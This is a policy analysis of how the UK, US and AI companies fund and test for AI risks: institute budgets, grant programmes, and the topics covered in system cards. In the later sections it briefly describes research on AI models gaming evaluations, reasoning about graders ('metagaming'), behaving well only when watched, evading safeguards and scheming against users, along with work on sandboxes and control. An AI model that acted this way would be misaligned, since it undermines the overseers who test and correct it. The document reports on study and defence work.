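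The claim about risk is a weak explanation for the new name, because the trend began in August 2023, eighteen months before the letter and before the government had chosen the word "safety". It could still explain some of the work. Kyle wrote that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, which would have been unnecessary if it was already doing so. He also repeated a warning that danger may come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, which fits the continued work on misalignment.

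In its research agenda, the institute attributes changes in its programme to shifts in AI's abilities and risks, and also to "government and international priorities". That account is more believable than either the complete pivot some critics saw or no change at all. Ministers added one team, removed one topic from the remit and left most of the research programme in place. In its *Performance report* for the year of the renaming, DSIT said only that the name reflected the institute's focus on national security.

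### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced four programmes under the heading "AI Security", worth £415 million in total.

| Programme | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | 24% |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 | 16% |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 29% |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | 70 | 17% |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 14% |
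| *Total* | *415* | *100%* |

The first two rows are a single biosecurity initiative, so biosecurity gets 40% of the government's new "AI security" money, cyber defence 31% and the AI Security Institute 29%. More than two-thirds of the money therefore goes to programmes outside the institute.

Most of that money also pays for defensive uses of AI. The vulnerability centre will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to improve the country's defences. The Shield includes a £25 million fund for British companies that make such tools. The biosecurity lab will begin with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will cover a wide range of biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI".

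Better vaccines protect people against natural pathogens as well as those a terrorist makes with a chatbot's help. Counting the whole £165 million as spending on AI misuse would therefore overstate that spending, but excluding it all would understate it, because better defences reduce the harm that misuse could cause. "AI security" covers both protection from AI and protection using AI, and a budget heading doesn't separate the two.

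The package has no budget line for misalignment. Some of the institute's £120 million will presumably pay for it, so misalignment's share of the £415 million is between 0% and 29%. Biosecurity and cyber defence get at least 71%. The government's total spending shifted towards those two areas because it funded other programmes, regardless of how the institute spends its share. This doesn't mean that the institute moved its own money away from misalignment.

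OpenAI has promised the biosecurity lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Counting these contributions at face value would raise the package to £615 million and biosecurity's share from 40% to 59%. They shouldn't be counted that way, because credits are valued at what the company would otherwise have charged for the service, which may be far more than it costs to provide. The lab will be an independent non-profit, so neither these contributions nor the £100 million in public money will appear in the institute's budget.

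Security's share of the AI package depends on the total used. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the itemised allocations and got £621 million, which makes security two-thirds of the total. Four days later, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the AI funding in the Budget itself at more than £700 million. With that total, security's share falls below 60%, unless the extra money included more for security.

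Some funding for structural risk is not labelled as security spending. The government promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, and *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists a further £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute. Both sums are small next to £415 million, and a search for "safety" or "security" would miss them, but they may be the government's most direct spending on how AI affects people's livelihoods.

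### The American institute

The United States provides a simpler comparison because Congress sets a yearly funding limit. For fiscal 2024, it allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal 2026, it provided up to $10 million for CAISI, the same body under its new name, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The limit fell slightly after adjusting for inflation.

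The institute's remit changed more than its spending. The Biden administration had wanted standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name in June 2025, he stressed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and asked the center to look for security flaws and foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries.

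Some of this work predated the new name. In late 2024 the institute had joined its British counterpart in testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological and cyber abilities before their release. The clearest addition was a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on performance, cost and security, and checked how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Lutnick's instructions are a better guide to the center's work than the name he gave it, since neither "standards" nor "innovation" suggests an evaluation of this kind.

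Comparisons with Britain often exaggerate the gap in funding. The British institute receives £66 million a year (about $88 million), about nine times CAISI's 2026 budget of about $10 million. That is still a very large gap for two bodies with similar jobs. The Star compares CAISI's budget with £360 million (about $480 million) of British government money, a ratio of 48 to one, but at £66 million a year the British figure must cover several years.

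Congress may soon change both CAISI's name and its funding. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, adding "security" to the name but keeping the initials. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The total of $120 million is less than the £120 million (about $160 million) that Britain added to its institute's funding in a single announcement.

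Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called its $20 million for the center "insufficient" because the center would have too many responsibilities for that amount. He proposed one amendment to provide $100 million a year and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman also supported a higher figure but postponed the decision.

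Even if the bill passes, it will only authorise spending, and a separate appropriations bill will have to provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for a group of agencies that includes NIST, NASA and the Justice Department. Obernolte's $100 million would be roughly an eighth of one percent of that, so the size of the budget isn't the main obstacle. The fiscal 2027 appropriation is the key figure for studying whether names affect funding. If it doubles before the bill gets a vote, the new name can't be the reason.

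### Institutes elsewhere

Canada set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its French name uses the word *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security, so it matches both the old and new names of the British institute. The Canadian institute also shares the initials CAISI with the renamed American center, so a search for "CAISI" will mix the two countries' spending.

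Japan chose the name AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, but The Star describes the body, which opened in 2026, as an "AI security center". Someone who used press articles to count how many governments had moved from "safety" to "security" could easily have included Australia by mistake.

The institutes' joint network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has also dropped "safety" from its name. By March 2026, according to Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, it was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes a method without specifying which risks the members measure, which may make it easier for governments with different priorities to stay in the network.

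The European Union's AI Office, created in 2024, never had "safety" or "security" in its name. It is a regulator inside the European Commission, so its choice of risks can be compared with a research institute's, but its budget and staff can't. The code of practice published in 2025 to help developers comply with EU law singles out four dangers from the most advanced models: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation. The British institute's research domains of dual-use science, autonomous systems, cyber misuse and human influence cover nearly all of this. The two lists are very similar even though the bodies have different names and powers. The main difference is criminal misuse, which Britain added as a domain when it changed its institute's name.

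## Which topics did government research grants pay for?

The largest grant programme from Britain's AI institute pays for research on misalignment, although it opened five months after the government added "security" to the institute's name. American grants moved towards defending AI systems from attack. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, ruled out proposals on this topic, but in 2026 it helped launch a programme with it as one of three main topics. Foundations and companies help fund some of these programmes, so the topics don't reflect only governments' priorities.

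| Programme | Launched | Sum | Topics named in the call | Topics of the awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | February 2023 | $20 million over two years | Robustness, monitoring, interpretability, guarantees of safety | First round: 11 projects, mostly on robots, vehicles, power systems and learning methods |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | May 2024, open from October | £4 million, the first phase of a promised £8.5 million | AI's effects on society and infrastructure, including AI agents | 20 projects on sector failures, agents, work, privacy and false information |
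| Challenge Fund (UK) | March 2025 | £5 million | Misuse, control, alignment, resilience | – |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | July 2025 | £15 million at launch, over £27 million by February 2026 | Alignment and control | 60 projects, in fields from mathematics to economics |
| AI Forge (US) | June 2026 | No total at launch | Interpretability, control, defence against attackers | – |

AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund's aims but lists no awards, and AI Forge had not yet made any awards when its organisers published the topics.

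Two other programmes are easier to classify. Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Delaney and colleagues mentioned, is run by the British research agency ARIA and funds only work on mathematical proofs of safety. It has more than twice the Alignment Project's funding. The EU's AI Office divided a tender into lots by risk, so each lot's title gives its category. Canada's AI institute is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so adding Canada's own C$50 million to the British total may count some money twice.

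### How to code a call by risk

Coding a grant call means assigning it to a risk category. The call's title, its text and its list of awards can each point to a different category, so each gets its own code. The coder decides which harm the research would reduce if it succeeded, then picks the matching domain from the MIT AI Risk Repository. A research method such as interpretability is not a risk category, so a project on it gets a code only if the applicants name the harm. The coder then adds up the money awarded in each category, or counts the awards if the funder hasn't published the amounts. A second person should code the same material independently to show how much the results depend on judgement.

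Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants are a good test. The word "systemic" suggests structural risk (mostly domain 6). The guide for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), was already much broader. It covered ten sectors, from education to transport, as well as overreliance on AI, insurance and the ways AI agents might interact. For the awards, AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* gives project titles and a line on each theme, which is enough for a rough coding:

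| Main subject | Projects | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in one sector, such as finance, clinical care, courts or self-driving cars | 5 | 7 (unreliability) or 5 (overreliance) |
| How AI agents behave, choose and interact | 5 | 7, or 2 for the more security-minded |
| Skills, workplaces, local government, learning from incidents | 4 | 5 or 6 |
| Privacy and confidential data | 3 | 2 |
| False information | 2 | 3 or 4 |
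| Unclear from the title | 1 | – |

Few of the 20 projects are mainly about structural risk. The number under domain 7 could be from three to ten, depending on how the coder treats the first two rows. AISI did not publish the grant amounts, but each was at most £200,000. If AISI spent the full £4 million, all 20 projects must have received the maximum, so each topic's share of the projects equals its share of the money.

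The title and the awards differ because AISI used "systemic" to describe the remedy, while the MIT scheme classifies harms. In AISI's own example, misinformation, training a model to be more factual was out of scope, but helping people recognise trustworthy content was in scope. The MIT scheme would give both the same risk code. AISI also seems to have made at least one exception, funding a project on "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory" that was meant to help AI systems make safer and more aligned choices. That sounds like work on the AI itself.

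### American grants before and after

NSF announced the earliest programme in the table in February 2023, in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed misalignment among the dangers, describing it as AI systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". NSF also refused to fund work that made systems safer mainly as a side effect of better performance. Ren and colleagues made much the same distinction a year later when they criticised safetywashing.

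The first awards were more conventional. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, only two of which were about generative AI. One, at Harvard, sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. The other developed ways to check and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences, such as text. Most of the rest dealt with machines that must cope with unfamiliar conditions, including self-driving cars, home robots and power grids. The MIT scheme classifies that problem as unreliability, not misalignment. But Open Philanthropy filed its $5 million contribution under potential risks from advanced AI, so the funders categorised the same money differently.

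The rules in NSF's call for proposals probably explain much of this. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their whole system and under what conditions it would hold. Those requesting more than $800,000 also had to experiment on a real system. In 2023, these requirements were much easier to meet with a robot than with a chatbot. NSF had also invited work on general-purpose models, so the awards may reflect which researchers were ready to apply more than which risks NSF considered worst.

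AI Forge came three years later. NSF runs it with DARPA, the American military's research agency, and CAISI, the renamed AI safety institute. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges "for national security", five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The last group concerns attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data or an agent that an enemy has taken over. None of the 15 mainly aims to stop people from using AI to attack others, so anyone who coded "national security" as misuse would misclassify the whole programme.

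Much of the control research is about misalignment. DARPA blames many AI failures on goals that developers specified badly, or that a model learned in training and then applied wrongly in a new situation. It wants sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can do) designed for agents that may not be trustworthy. It also wants tests for deception that a model can't pass just by detecting that it is being tested.

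The research topics changed as well as the wording. Both calls cover interpretability and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but work on attackers was out of scope in 2023 and makes up a third of the challenges in the later call. The sandboxes are also new, probably because there were few capable agents to contain in 2023. The change on attackers may be weak evidence about American priorities as a whole, because NSF funds cybersecurity research through other programmes and may have excluded it in 2023 to avoid overlap.

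The total funding for AI Forge is also hard to estimate. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reports about $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with several awards a year. Ten projects could therefore cost anywhere from less than the first round of the NSF programme to nearly three times as much. DARPA received almost 130 responses when it asked universities about their expertise, but those were not funding applications.

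### Britain: from systemic safety to security to alignment

AISI opened the systemic grants on 15 October 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, ministers stressed deepfakes, misinformation, cyber attacks and unexpected failures in sectors such as finance. Applications closed on 26 November, 11 weeks before AISI became the AI Security Institute. Outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, and AISI announced the 20 winners under its new name. One project will develop training on AI risks for union workers, which few people would call security.

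The government launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, 19 days after the renaming, so it should show the effect of the new name best. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers linked it to the institute's "renewed security focus" and gave AI misuse as their example of an area critical to national security. The research priorities were more mixed. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four of them:

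- safeguards against misuse
- methods for controlling AI systems
- alignment with human intentions
- resilience of systems and infrastructure

Two of the four priorities, control and alignment, addressed misalignment, and one addressed misuse. Only resilience clearly continued the theme of the systemic grants. The priorities don't show how AISI divided the £5 million, because most of the money could have gone to any one of them.

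Applications to the Challenge Fund closed on 1 August, according to the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025). The Alignment Project had opened two days earlier with £15 million, three times the Challenge Fund's budget, and offered grants of up to £1 million, five times the Challenge Fund's limit. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), the biggest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. By that estimate, the new fund, worth about $20 million, was larger than Open Philanthropy's annual spending in the area. However, Transformer used a narrow definition, and Coefficient's own figure for all technical safety research in 2024 is $46 million.

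Officials described the new programme in terms of security. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals, first to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even if they try to, and second to design systems that don't try. Many researchers would call the first goal control and the second alignment, but AISI calls both "alignment". DARPA defines "control" as getting AI to carry out human intentions reliably, which would usually count as alignment. Both governments fund both kinds of research, but a keyword comparison would make it look as if Britain funds only alignment and America only control.

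Kyle, still technology secretary, said in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* that alignment had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one". In February he had told Parliament much the same about security. Because he described each new emphasis as the original one, his statements give little help in dating a change of priorities.

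The calls for proposals are better evidence, and they show that the topics changed. In 2024 AISI did not accept research that focused on AI models. By mid-2025 it was offering far more money for research on how to make models behave as intended. Of the 20 systemic projects, perhaps the five on agents and their choices would have suited the Alignment Project, but the union training probably would not have.

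Some of the same proposals may still have gone to more than one fund. AISI let unsuccessful applicants to the two earlier funds reuse their applications, according to its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It also accepted work on software security and data privacy if applicants linked it to AI safety and security risks. A team could therefore have sent one idea to a "systemic", a "security" and an "alignment" fund within a year. For this reason, the Alignment Project's total of more than 800 applications is a poor measure of interest in alignment.

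AISI screened those applications for relevance and shortlisted 101. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system that checks its own hypotheses and has little capacity to pursue aims of its own. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could stop AI systems from misbehaving. The third project, at Stanford, is harder to classify. Its researchers want to make training results more predictable. They will test whether their method also speeds up training and improves performance, and whether predictability helps them steer models towards aligned behaviour. If predictability doesn't help with steering, the project will look more like general AI research, which NSF's 2023 rules would have excluded.

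The move towards alignment may also have been brief. When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said applications for a second round would open that summer. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. Annual British funding for alignment would therefore show a sharp rise and then a fall, but the fall could simply reflect a gap between programmes.

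### Who chose the topics?

Only part of the Alignment Project's £27 million is British government money. The other backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia. OpenAI promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributed, but Manifund notes that no figure has been published. The British government's share is also unclear, but it can't be more than £21.4 million and could be much less.

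Some of the total may not be cash either. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch. If the original £15 million included these credits, a third of it could have been computing time that only Amazon could supply.

Co-funders can affect which projects win. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants that each funder might score proposals by its own criteria. It also recommended that projects AISI funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general. Longer projects may therefore have depended more on the partners' money. A list of who paid for each grant would show whether the government's own choices differed from those of its partners.

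OpenAI is unlikely to have influenced the choice of topic. The government announced OpenAI's contribution in February 2026, five months after applications closed and three months after AISI had planned to make its decisions. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would increase the number of projects without affecting how they were chosen. Anthropic and Amazon could have influenced the topic because they were partners from the start. AISI led the programme and may have chosen alignment by itself, but it may also have found that alignment was the topic companies would help pay for.

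Partners' money also raises a topic's share of the total even when partners have no say in what gets funded and the government divides its own money the same way. AISI's partners in the systemic grants, which covered workers, privacy and disinformation, were public research funders. The companies joined the alignment programme. Part of the difference in size between the two programmes therefore reflects what companies were willing to support.

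Open Philanthropy's role in the NSF programme suggests that a co-funder can have limited influence. It supplied $5 million, presumably a quarter of the $20 million. NSF barred the foundations' employees from taking part in any proposal, and most of the first awards funded the kind of engineering that universities were already doing.

Companies have influenced AI Forge, though none has announced a contribution of money. The three main topics came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Six months later, eight frontier developers met officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and agreed on the detailed challenges. DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That argument is more convincing for control than for interpretability, because companies had long neglected control in their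 papers but not interpretability. DARPA answers that military users need something more specific, such as explanations that an operator can act on during a mission.

The organisers also described AI Forge differently to different audiences. Officials offered companies a way to "expand national security credibility". On LessWrong, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* presented the same programme as a step towards government and military use of alignment research. Both descriptions fit the 15 challenges, so a coder could reasonably classify the programme under security or misalignment, depending on which description they had read.

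## Which risks are AI models tested for before release?

Before releasing a model, frontier AI companies test it mostly for misalignment and for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They publish the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies the model. In one card from September 2026, Anthropic devoted 42% of the pages about risk to misalignment, 24% to weapons and cyberattacks, and about 2% to bias against social groups. Page counts are only a rough guide to how much testing a company did.

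### From threat model to decision

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers first write a *threat model*, which describes who could cause harm and how. They then test whether the AI model has the abilities that harm would require, compare the results with a threshold, and decide whether and how to release the model.

The biology tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, are a typical example. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with biological safeguards and kept Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards,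 for vetted users. Anthropic tests the model's abilities without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what it can do, and tests the safeguards separately.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to test for misuse. In automated tests, the model answers questions or carries out multi-step tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In human uplift trials, one group attempts a task with access to the model, and a control group attempts it without access. Automated tests are easy to repeat on every new model but poor at imitating a person who keeps trying and adjusting.

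The last two steps can happen quickly. In August 2026, after a few days of test results on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated the company's previous models only "High" for cyber attack. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after adding encryption, stricter isolation and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers would have access to the model's advanced cyber abilities at first.

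Deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold takes a lot of judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data but that its ratings are still "a function of vibes". He agreed with Anthropic that its November model did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but wanted to know what score would have reached it.

A number doesn't necessarily settle the question either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. Weeks later METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited that estimate when he disputed Anthropic's rating for autonomy. Because the estimate is so close to two, the answer depends on how each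 side measures the pace of research.

### Why companies list the same risks

A company's frontier safety framework determines which risks go through all four steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, a risk close to loss of control.

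*Whose Safety?* names two exceptions that cover discrimination. NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which requires review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as discriminatory outcomes.

The twelve companies borrow from one another, so their agreement on which risks to list is weaker evidence that those risks are the worst than it would be if each had reached its list independently. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI cited Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks to justify parts of its own, and based its criteria for choosing risks partly on Meta's. Regulation also pushes companies towards a common list. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), one developer's policy, has the same four main categories that the EU's code of practice singles out: cyber attack, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

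Companies that test for the same list of risks can also miss the same risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for third-party red-teaming because it had no procedure for outsiders to look for new kinds of risk before release. Without such a search, a company could pass every test on its list and still miss a danger that isn't on it.

### What OpenAI's framework asks for

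Coggins and colleagues classified how strongly OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company on each of the MIT list's 24 subdomains.

| What the framework does | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Demands testing | None |
| Requests some testing | Cyber attack and weapons (4.2), governance failure (6.5), dangerous capabilities (7.2) |
| Requests some research, without systematic testing | AI races (6.4), AI pursuing its own goals (7.1), lack of capability or robustness (7.3) |
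| Only allows testing | The other 18, including all those on discrimination, privacy, misinformation and human-computer interaction |

Even the three subdomains with requested tests are only partly covered. In subdomain 4.2, for example, OpenAI asked for research on nuclear and radiological weapons but not for systematic tests.

Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework demands nothing, because OpenAI's chief executive can go ahead without the company's safety advisers. The board can reverse the decision, but they count that as a request too. By this standard, hardly any voluntary company policy could demand anything, so the empty first row reflects self-regulation in general more than OpenAI in particular. Some of these practices must now also meet legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it complies with new Californian and European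 rules.

OpenAI gave priority to biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and AI self-improvement under criteria that required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defined severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Coggins and colleagues object that a harm can be severe without being measurable, new or sudden. Discrimination that slowly denies millions of people jobs or loans could fail both the "net new" and "instantaneous" criteria.

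The "measurable" criterion also makes inclusion in the framework depend on whether a risk can be tested for, as well as how dangerous it is. A risk may qualify once researchers invent a good test for it, even if nobody thinks it has become more likely or more severe.

### Three ways to count tests

The number of tests, the simplest measure of testing effort, depends on what counts as one test. The AI Security Institute's 50 tasks on self-replication could count as 50 tests or one. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks to check Astra for misaligned behaviour. If each task counted as a test, tests for misalignment would far outnumber those in every other category.

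Pages are easier to count than tests, but they can rank the risks differently. Anthropic's September card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 describes four named tests of cyber ability in six pages and two named tests of biological prediction and design in seven.

Expert hours come closest to what testing costs in labour. For a biology exercise in November, Anthropic had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, with 16 hours for the task. If these were all different people and they used all their time, the exercise took

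$$2 \times 16 \times 16 = 512 \text{ hours},$$

or about three months of full-time work for one person, before anybody graded the results. Yet human-run biology tests filled only two pages of the September card, while automated ones filled 11. A page count would suggest that Anthropic puts most of its biology effort into automated tests, and a count of hours could easily suggest the opposite.

Companies don't usually publish their testing hours, so page counts are often the best available measure. The table covers the 125 pages about risk in Anthropic's September card, counting each section from the page where it starts.

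| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 52 | 42% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | 13% |
| Cyber attack | 14 | 11% |
| Autonomy, mainly AI doing AI research | 9 | 7% |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) | 9 | 7% |
| Bias, political balance and elections | 7 | 6% |
| Harmful requests | 5 | 4% |
| Malicious use of agents | 4 | 3% |
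| Mental health | 4 | 3% |
| Child safety | 2 | 2% |
| How Anthropic assesses risk | 3 | 2% |

Misuse, which includes weapons, cyber attack, harmful requests and malicious agents, takes up 31% of the pages, less than misalignment. Only three of the seven pages in the bias row cover tests of bias against social groups. No section is about jobs, inequality or concentrated power.

The total leaves out 27 pages on whether the model might have welfare, because most people wouldn't call that a risk, although the MIT list includes it. Adding those pages would make welfare 18% of the total, more than either weapons or cyber attack, and reduce misalignment to 34%.

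The card alone understates how much Anthropic writes about misalignment. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for more than 60 pages that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Comparing page counts over time or between companies is less reliable. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages, while the September card has just over 210, but Anthropic may have edited more tightly rather than tested less. OpenAI's cards are much shorter, and *GPT-5.6*, another Mowshowitz review, notes that they lack many things that Anthropic includes. OpenAI may have tested a topic without reporting it in the card.

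### Which risks gained and lost ground

Companies' frameworks and choice of tests are a better guide to change than page counts, and they show growing attention to misalignment. Several companies added sections on misalignment, autonomous replication or harmful manipulation to their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's 2025 framework called only for research on AI pursuing its own goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had begun requiring models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before staff could use them.

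New evidence explains at least part of this. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after what it calls the Hugging Face incident exposed weaknesses in them. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber tests. Published risk updates like this are rare, and the evidence for this one came from tests for a different risk.

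Testers also pay more attention to whether a model detects that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only when observed would pass. Anthropic's September card has 15 pages on signs that a model is reasoning about its grader, how far to trust the alignment results, and whether the model could evade safeguards, compared with 14 pages in its chapter on cyber attack.

OpenAI measures "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised its metagaming section to separate models that only think about grading from those that act on these thoughts in a way that undermines the test. It also removed a chart to avoid confusion. Anyone tracking this behaviour over time has to check which definition each figure uses.

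In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model "Medium" risk for persuasion, the same rating it gave the model for biological and chemical weapons, and released it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion. The company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

Founders Pledge called Google the only major developer whose framework formally tracks manipulation, but Anthropic's September card also mentions a threshold for it and gives the subject two pages. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell in the threshold's "Tier 2" range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people.

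Interest in persuasion may have fallen less than it appears, because some of the testing may now be done under other labels. Coggins and colleagues criticise OpenAI for releasing o1 despite its persuasion rating, and cite allegations that AI models' persuasive abilities have contributed to deaths. One of their sources concerns a teenager's suicide. OpenAI now tests how Astra responds to conversations about self-harm and whether it encourages emotional reliance in users under 18, but it lists these tests under model safety rather than persuasion.

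*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released their models. It found that reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse, often superficial and declining.

Developers sometimes also drop a test because models have become too good at it. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores. It also replaced many of its standard safety tests with harder examples taken from real conversations. Someone counting tests would see the two dropped tests as a cut in prompt-injection testing, although OpenAI still tested for it in other ways.

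### What outside testers add

Anthropic runs most of its tests itself, but outsiders check some of the same risks. At the AI Security Institute, cyber and AI specialists probe models by hand, because automated tests often miss the full extent of what a model can do. They try to find out how little human help an AI agent needs to complete an attack. For autonomous systems, the institute's researchers break a dangerous ability such as self-replication into smaller abilities and build a test for each. They use methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to find possible routes to failure.

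The institute also publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it keeps some of its methods and research aims secret, so no public document can fully show how it divides its effort. Some of its results appear in companies' system cards. For example, the alignment chapter of Anthropic's November card has a section on the institute's tests.

The AI Safety Fund pays other organisations to develop tests and safeguards. Its backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. Their titles and recipients suggest the following split:

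| Topic | Projects |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 4 |
| Cyber attack | 3 |
| Groups of interacting AI agents | 2 |
| Models that scheme against their users | 1 |
| Resistance to attackers in general | 1 |

The seven projects on biology and cyber attack fit the companies' frameworks, partly because the fund had asked for proposals on those two topics, along with AI agents and synthetic content such as deepfakes. None of the 11 titles mentions synthetic content. The two projects on interacting agents are more surprising, since Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on that topic. The forum didn't publish the size of each grant, so the split of the money could be quite different from the split of projects.

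Neither group of testers does much to fill the gap in bias testing. Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports with the AI Security Institute and similar testers because those reports focused on other subjects, such as biosecurity. They found broader and more rigorous work on bias, harmful content and unequal performance among 248 sources published after models came out, most of them by outsiders. Outsiders usually can't test a model for bias early enough to affect its release.

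### Can other harms wait until after release?

Companies have a reasonable argument for testing the most severe harms first. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, fixing the model afterwards won't undo the damage. A company can correct a biased model, and the harm often depends on how people use it. The same bias matters much more in a tool that screens job applicants than in one that suggests recipes. Reuel and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's properties from its effects on society, and accept that many of those effects depend on how people deploy it.

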